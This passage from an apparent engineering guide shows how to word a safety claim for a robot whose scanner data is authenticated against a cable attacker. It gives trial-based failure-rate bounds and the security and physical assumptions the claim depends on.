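A claim should name the attacker, the tested version and the limits of the evidence. The claim below uses the running example and assumes the robot has passed the whole test plan, with 500 sled trials for each of six conditions: altered frames, replayed frames, frames signed with the wrong key, late frames, a lost verifier and a decoy.

> This claim applies to the robot with the hardware, software and settings listed in the test report. A frame that fails its check never extends the time the robot may keep moving. An attacker who controls only the cable between the front scanner and the verifier can halt the robot, but can't make it hit a person the scanner detects. The robot stopped before contact in all 3,000 trials under randomly chosen conditions. At 95% confidence, its failure rate is below 0.1% for this mixture of conditions and below 0.6% for each condition alone.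 These rates do not apply if an attacker chooses the conditions.

The claim depends on these assumptions:

1. The attacker doesn't have the scanner's keys and doesn't control its firmware, the verifier or the safety controller.
2. The message authentication code and the hash function remain secure.
3. People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s. The robot moves at no more than 1.0 m/s, reacts within 0.2 s and brakes within 0.5 s.
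4. The scanner has an open view of the whole distance that the robot relies on when a reading is missing.
5. Nobody uses light, radio waves or other physical means to hide a person from the scanner. Decoys and false signals may still halt the robot.
6. After any change to the sensors, firmware, settings or layout, the operator repeats the affected tests before relying on the claim again.

The trials support only the failure rates. The statement about the attacker on the cable rests on the design, the exhaustive test of the tagged fields and the independent testers' report, so the assessor needs all three. The assessor could use a mannequin to disprove any claim by the manufacturer that false reports of a person can't halt its robot.
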